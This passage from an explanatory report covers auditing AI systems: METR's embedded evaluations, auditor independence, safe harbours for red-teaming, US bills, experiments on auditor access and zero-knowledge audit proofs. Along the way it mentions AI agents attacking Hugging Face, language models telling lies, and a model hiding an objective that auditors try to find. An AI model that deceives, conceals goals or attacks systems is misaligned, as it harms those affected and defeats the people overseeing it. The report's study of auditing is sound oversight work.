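The review of Anthropic's misalignment section fits AAL-1 at best, because it relied on a single document written by the company. The Hugging Face investigation is harder to place because METR read unusually sensitive raw evidence, but OpenAI supplied all of it and set the dates. Employee-like access brings METR closer to AAL-2. To reach AAL-4, evaluators would have to establish that the company had not withheld a model or a set of transcripts, and access to its internal tools would not be enough to establish this.

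The proposal also requires auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and to treat the findings as expired when those conditions change. METR's judgement about the July models would need such conditions. If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, a large jump in ability should prompt a new review.

### A few insiders or many outsiders?

Evaluators inside a company can examine things that other researchers never see. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so researchers testing ChatGPT could not have studied it. Outsiders also could not have known that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than its public report suggested.

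The main objection is that the evaluators are not independent enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would probably treat some such ties as conflicts of interest.

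METR's record is better than this criticism suggests. In May, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It later published an updated review alongside the original, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Evaluators who only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have written that review, or the one in October. But Gyges is right about authority, since Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, while a bank cannot send its supervisors away.

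Some rules on evaluators' independence would help without a change in the law. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues go further and call for compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want an oversight body for auditors, modelled on the one for accounting firms in the United States.

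The other weakness is that the group of evaluators is still small, even though Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with several organisations, including Hugging Face. A large body of independent researchers would bring more kinds of expertise and could check one another's results. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Almost nobody can repeat a test on a model that only six visiting evaluators may use. Embedded evaluators could partly make up for this by publishing their test methods, so that others could try them on released models.

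### Legal protection for uninvited researchers

A researcher testing whether a chatbot will help someone commit a crime has to ask it for that help. The request may break the company's terms of use, and the company could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. Invited evaluators have a contract that permits such tests, while other researchers depend on the company tolerating them.

A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects people who follow certain rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test in good faith and disclose problems responsibly. A company can make such a promise immediately but can also withdraw it. A law would be harder to withdraw and could also protect researchers from claims by third parties.

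Legal protection for researchers calls for caution because their work can harm third parties. For example, a careless tester might trick a company's chatbot into revealing customers' medical records, then leave them on an unprotected website. If the law shielded all research from liability, the customers might have nobody to sue. Brundage and colleagues therefore want "targeted" safe harbours that cover only researchers and auditors who follow established good practice, and that leave victims a remedy. Much would depend on who defines good practice, because companies that wrote the rules could exclude the tests they liked least.

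Even a generous safe harbour would make ordinary testing of released products safer for researchers, but it would not give them access to transcripts or internal models.

### Proposals in Congress

US lawmakers have proposed replacing some of these invitations with legal duties, but none of the proposals was law as of 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the news site Transformer, compares the three main bills. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of the most advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

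Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would give the company a strong reason to cooperate with evaluators. But the approval would come too late for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's comparison with banks, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect, so even if Congress passed it immediately, outside evaluators would depend largely on invitations until the middle of 2028.

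## Experiments on how much access an audit needs

An evaluator who gets ten days in a company's offices, or one internal report, rarely learns what more access would have revealed. Researchers can study this by taking a model whose faults they already know, letting a simulated auditor see only part of it, and measuring how far the auditor's result is from the truth. Others have tried to avoid the dispute over access by using cryptography, which can let a company prove an audit result without showing anyone its model or data.

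### How many people does a disparity test need?

However cooperative the developer is, an auditor who measures a group disparity on a sample will be off by some amount through chance. Suppose a bank's program rejects 30% of applicants in one group and 20% in another, so the true gap is 10 percentage points. The auditor sees the decisions on n randomly chosen people from each group. The 95% margin of error on the gap is

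margin = 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / n + 0.2 × 0.8 / n)

With 100 people per group, the margin of error is 11.9 points. An auditor whose sample matched the true rates exactly would still have to report a gap between −2 and 22 points, a range that includes zero. About six in ten audits of this size would fail to establish the disparity, and about one in twenty would find no gap or a gap in the wrong direction.

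With 2,000 people per group, the margin falls to 2.7 points and the range is 7.3 to 12.7, so the auditor can be confident that the gap is real. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 20 times as many people make the result only about 4.5 times as precise. If one in twenty of those 2,000 people is a single parent, an auditor comparing single parents again has only 100 per group.

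### What minimisation and anonymisation do to the result

Organisations that share data with auditors often cut it down or disguise it first to protect privacy. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested how this affects an audit. They trained one model on about 25,800 records to predict whether people released on parole in the US state of Georgia would reoffend, and another on about 222,000 records to predict which low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. They set aside 30% of the records for the audit and measured each model's racial disparity on them, then cut down or disguised those records and measured it again.

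The simulated auditor had one of three kinds of access. In the most restricted, the auditor saw only total correct and incorrect predictions for each group, like the totals Amsterdam gave the journalists. In the second, the auditor had individual records and either the model's predictions or the ability to run the model. In the third, the auditor had records with the true outcomes but no predictions, and had to train a replica from a description of the model's type and settings.

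The totals remained useful for auditing even after the researchers applied differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's record is among them. The noise is set by a number called epsilon, and a lower epsilon means more noise. In the version Zaccour and colleagues used, the noise changes each count by 1/epsilon on average, which is 2 people at an epsilon of 0.5 and 20 at 0.05. With 1,000 people in the sample, an epsilon of about 0.5 was enough for an auditor to draw the right conclusion. With more than 5,000, an epsilon of 0.05 was enough. Estimates of the gap's exact size were less reliable. With 5,000 people and an epsilon of 0.05, fewer than half of them fell within the range that the complete data gave.

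In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only totals to investigate the tax administration's algorithm for detecting childcare-benefit fraud, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. But an auditor who has only totals by gender cannot examine the results for single mothers or look for the cause of a gap between men and women.

Individual records let an auditor ask such questions, but they were easier to spoil. The table shows how often the auditor's estimate still fell within the 95% range calculated from the complete audit data.

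| Change to the individual records | Estimates still within the range |
|---|---|
| Auditor gets only 30% of the records | 68% |
| 1% of values missing from the five most important inputs, for the disadvantaged group only; auditor has predictions | 72% |
| The same gaps; auditor has to train a replica | 25% |
| Artificial records replace the real ones | 8% at most |

Many estimates outside the range were still close enough for the auditor to reach the right conclusion. Very small samples were more misleading. When the true gap in the parole model was 7 points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people showed a gap in the wrong direction. By the formula above, chance alone should reverse the gap in only about 1% of samples of that size. The study's figure is probably higher because the researchers also retrained the model on 100 different splits of the data and resampled each audit set. An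 auditor of one fixed model would make this mistake less often.

Removing inputs from the records matters if the auditor then has to run the model on the remaining inputs. The parole model's estimates became unreliable after the researchers removed the five to seven least important inputs, and the insurance model's did after only two or three. Where the disparity was large, the missing inputs made it look smaller. An auditor who doesn't have the full list of inputs may not notice that any are missing.

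Artificial data was the worst option. The researchers used four programs that generate imitations of real records from their statistical patterns. Whenever the real data showed a disparity, the imitations understated it, and those from one program, PrivBayes, suggested equal treatment regardless of the real disparity. This is a reason not to release artificial records in place of real ones, as Rotterdam might have done. The journalists there could tell that their artificial dataset was mostly reliable only because they also had the real one. Their method of changing one attribute at a time may also be less affected by this problem, because it measures how the model responds to a change and depends less on the exact mix of people in the data.

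Training a replica worked if the auditor had enough data. For the parole model, the auditor needed about 160% more records than the original audit set to get reliable estimates. The replica also depends on an accurate description of the original. In 2023 the French group La Quadrature du Net rebuilt the family-benefits fund's fraud model, but it could not query the original and had no labelled records, so it tested its replica on invented profiles.

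The experiments made the auditor's task easier in some ways than it would be in practice. The researchers compared only two racial groups, assumed that the true outcomes were known, and introduced one defect at a time, whereas real datasets often have several. To create cases of high disparity, they moved 95% of the people with a positive prediction into the disadvantaged group. The finding that auditors can still spot a strong bias in poor data therefore comes from tests of extreme bias.

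### Access, data or computing power?

Goyal and colleagues let their auditor look inside a model, which Zaccour and colleagues never did. They also varied the number of queries and the computing power available to analyse the answers. Their auditor was a "probe", a small neural network trained to carry out the audit, and they used its number of weights as a proxy for computing power.

Each hidden layer of a neural network turns the numbers from the layer before it into new ones, and the last step produces a raw score, which becomes the prediction. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the prediction. The next level added the raw score, and further levels added the hidden layers one by one, starting with the one nearest the output.

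The first task was to estimate the demographic parity gap of small yes-or-no models, of which the researchers trained hundreds. With a reasonably large probe, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more access reduced it by only 1 to 3. This fits the sampling example, since the outputs already contain the answer and the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

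In the second task, the developer cheated by answering a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the prediction flipped. The probe gave each response a suspicion score, and the researchers measured its success by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose three manipulated responses score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The manipulated response scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how common manipulation is, so if manipulation is rare, most of the alarms from a probe with a high AUROC can still be false.

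The AUROC stayed at about 0.50 when the auditor saw only predictions, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe, because a bare "yes" contains no trace of the input that produced it. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. With all of them, the average AUROC was only about 0.69.

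The result is a strong argument against relying on predictions that a developer passes on, but it doesn't mean that an auditor without deeper access is helpless. The probe judged each response separately, whereas a human auditor could compare the responses with decisions real applicants had received. An auditor who held the weights would not need a probe, because they could run the query themselves and see whether the answer matched.

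The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. In each transcript, the model is told either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then asks whether a statement is true. A wrong answer counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got the same statement right when it wasn't. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. These are the average AUROC figures.

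| Transcripts for training the probe | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

A probe with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. These are averages, and results differed widely between models. Using only the text of the reply, the probe reached 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral's model, where more transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

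These scores fell sharply when the researchers tried the probes on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knows something after a user has stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie it was close to chance on two of the models, and training on more transcripts often lowered the scores. The probes had probably learned to recognise replies given under an instruction to lie, rather than lying in general. An auditor usually wants to find lies that the model was not told to tell, so 0.67 is the more realistic estimate of how well such a probe would work.

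Goyal and colleagues also cite Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, in which teams looked for a language model's hidden objective. A team with access to the weights and training data found it, and the team limited to an API did not. The result supports giving auditors deeper access when they don't know in advance what is wrong. It doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, since the successful team had both.

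These experiments suggest that auditors should negotiate over several resources at once. If a company will not reveal its model's internals, an auditor measuring a fairness gap could ask for more queries instead and lose very little. An auditor who suspects the company of faking its answers should refuse that trade. The measured trade-offs between resources will not carry over directly to other audits, because the first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs and invented data. The experiments also never gave the probe the weights or the training data, which companies guard most closely.

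### Proving a result without revealing the model

An auditor may be able to answer some questions without seeing the secret material. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical procedure that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, an auditing system built on such proofs. If the city in the rent-allowance example adopted ZKAudit for the learned version of its screening program, an audit would go as follows.

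1. The city commits to its training data. For each past application it publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the file. Nobody can work out the file from the code, and the city cannot swap the file later, because a different file would give a different code.
2. The city trains the model. It takes the applications in an order set by public random numbers, so that it can't use the order to plant hidden behaviour. For each training step, it produces a proof that the new weights follow from the old weights and the committed applications.
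3. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
4. The auditor sends an audit function, which is a calculation to run on the data, the weights or both. Here the function calculates the share of applications in each group that the model would hold.
5. The city runs the calculation and publishes the answer, say 18% and 6%, with a proof that it used the committed files and weights.
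6. Anyone can check each proof in about 10 milliseconds without seeing a single application or weight.

The proofs work by turning the calculation into algebra. The city writes all the intermediate numbers into a large grid, and the steps of the calculation become equations between the cells. If one step adds x₁, x₂ and x₃ to get z, the equation is z − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) = 0. Steps that are hard to write as equations become look-ups in a public table. The city then encodes the grid as polynomials and commits to them.

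The auditor doesn't need to check every cell, because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the city has falsified even one number, the equations will fail at almost every point. Checking one random point, chosen after the city has committed, will almost certainly expose the fraud.

### What the proofs cost

Checking a proof takes little computation, but producing one takes far more than the original calculation. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues worked with small image classifiers and a film recommender. Proving one training step on one image took up to 328 seconds. They still estimated modest costs for whole audits. Checking a training set of 1,020 images for copyrighted pictures, or for its demographic make-up, would cost $108. Checking whether a recommender was suppressing an item would cost $0.42 to estimate the item's rank to within 5 percentage points,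 and $10.59 to within 1 point. The cost rises about 25 times because five times the precision requires 25 times the sample, as with group disparities.

The most expensive audit tested what the recommender would have done with different inputs. It required training the model twice with proofs, and cost $8,456. The researchers compare this with the $13 million that a large American company pays on average for a financial audit. This comparison makes the audit look cheaper than it would be for such a company, which would be running much larger models.

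Proving every training step would take too long for a large language model. Kaizen, another system, needs 882 seconds per step for a network with 10 million weights, so 100,000 steps in sequence would take almost three years. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore proves only how the finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer then runs the model on the texts and proves its score, which typically measures how well the model predicts each next word. An auditor could compare the scores on texts about two groups of people, or test a single article. If the model predicts the article unusually well, it may have memorised the text.

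Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, calculate an upper limit on the disparity without running the model. They use the model's weights and general statistics about the population, such as census figures, and prove that the calculation is correct. The limit applies to any group of people who fit those statistics, not just to one test set. But the true disparity may be much smaller, and the method covers only fairly simple types of model.

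| Work | What the proof covers | Weights in the model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | One training step on one image | 3.5 million | Up to 328 seconds |
| Zhang and colleagues | A limit on group disparity | 47 million | 343 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | Score on a text of 512 tokens | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | Score on a text of 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

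The figures for language models are rough estimates. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on made-up numbers and added up the results, rather than timing a complete proof about a real model. A text of 512 tokens is also only about a page. If each text needed its own proof, an audit with 1,000 of them would take one graphics chip about 14 hours for the smaller models, which is practical for an occasional audit but not for checking every answer a chatbot gives. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) likewise recommends full zero-knowledge audits for checks on demand, and sampling or trusted hardware for systems that handle a constant stream of requests.

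### Why a valid proof can still mislead

A commitment stops the city from changing its files afterwards, but it cannot show what the city left out beforehand. Suppose the city wants to prove how the model has treated real applicants. The model has held 180 of 1,000 applications from people born abroad and 60 of 1,000 from people born in the country. Before the city commits to the records, an official removes 130 of the 180 held applications from people born abroad. The committed data then contains 870 applications from this group, of which the model held 50, or 5.7%. The city can now prove that the model held applications from the two groups at almost the same rate, 5.7% against 6%. The proof is valid for the committed files, but it does not show that those files match the city's archive.

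If the city had secretly trained the model on additional files, it could not produce a proof of training, because the final weights would not follow from the committed files. But the city could still alter or select the files before training. If it started from an existing public model, the proof would also not cover the data used to train that model. The method of Liang and colleagues does not cover training data at all, so a developer could not use it to prove that it had avoided pirated books.

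Researchers acknowledge the problem. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues write that a complete audit also needs verified access to the data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that someone has authenticated the dataset, and puts forged data outside its scope. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), most work makes a similar assumption.

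One remedy is to have someone other than the developer vouch for the data. *ZKPROV* (2025) proposes proofs that a model's training data came from approved sources. In the city's case, the tax agency could sign each income record it supplies. Checking the signatures would expose an invented record but not a deleted one, because the remaining records would still have valid signatures. Someone outside the city would need to know how many applications there should be to notice that 130 are missing.

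*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) gets that information from the people whom the model judges. Each applicant sends the auditor a commitment to their application when they submit it. The auditor would then hold 2,000 commitments and could see that the city had accounted for only 1,870. The city also has to prove its answers for a random selection of these applications, so it would risk being caught if it used one model for the audit and another for the public. Outsiders cannot rule out such a switch with X's published code. Applicants would barely notice the extra 0.23 seconds each, and the later proofs take under 10 seconds per application for a model with 42.5 million weights. Someone would still have to check that the city had not padded the list with invented applicants.

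A zero-knowledge audit also checks only for what the auditor thinks to look for. Nathan Adams found the undisclosed function in New York's DNA software by reading the code. He could hardly have written an audit function to find it, because he had no reason to suspect it was there. The method is better suited to known questions that come up repeatedly, such as a benefits program's yearly error rates, than to the first outside investigation of a system.
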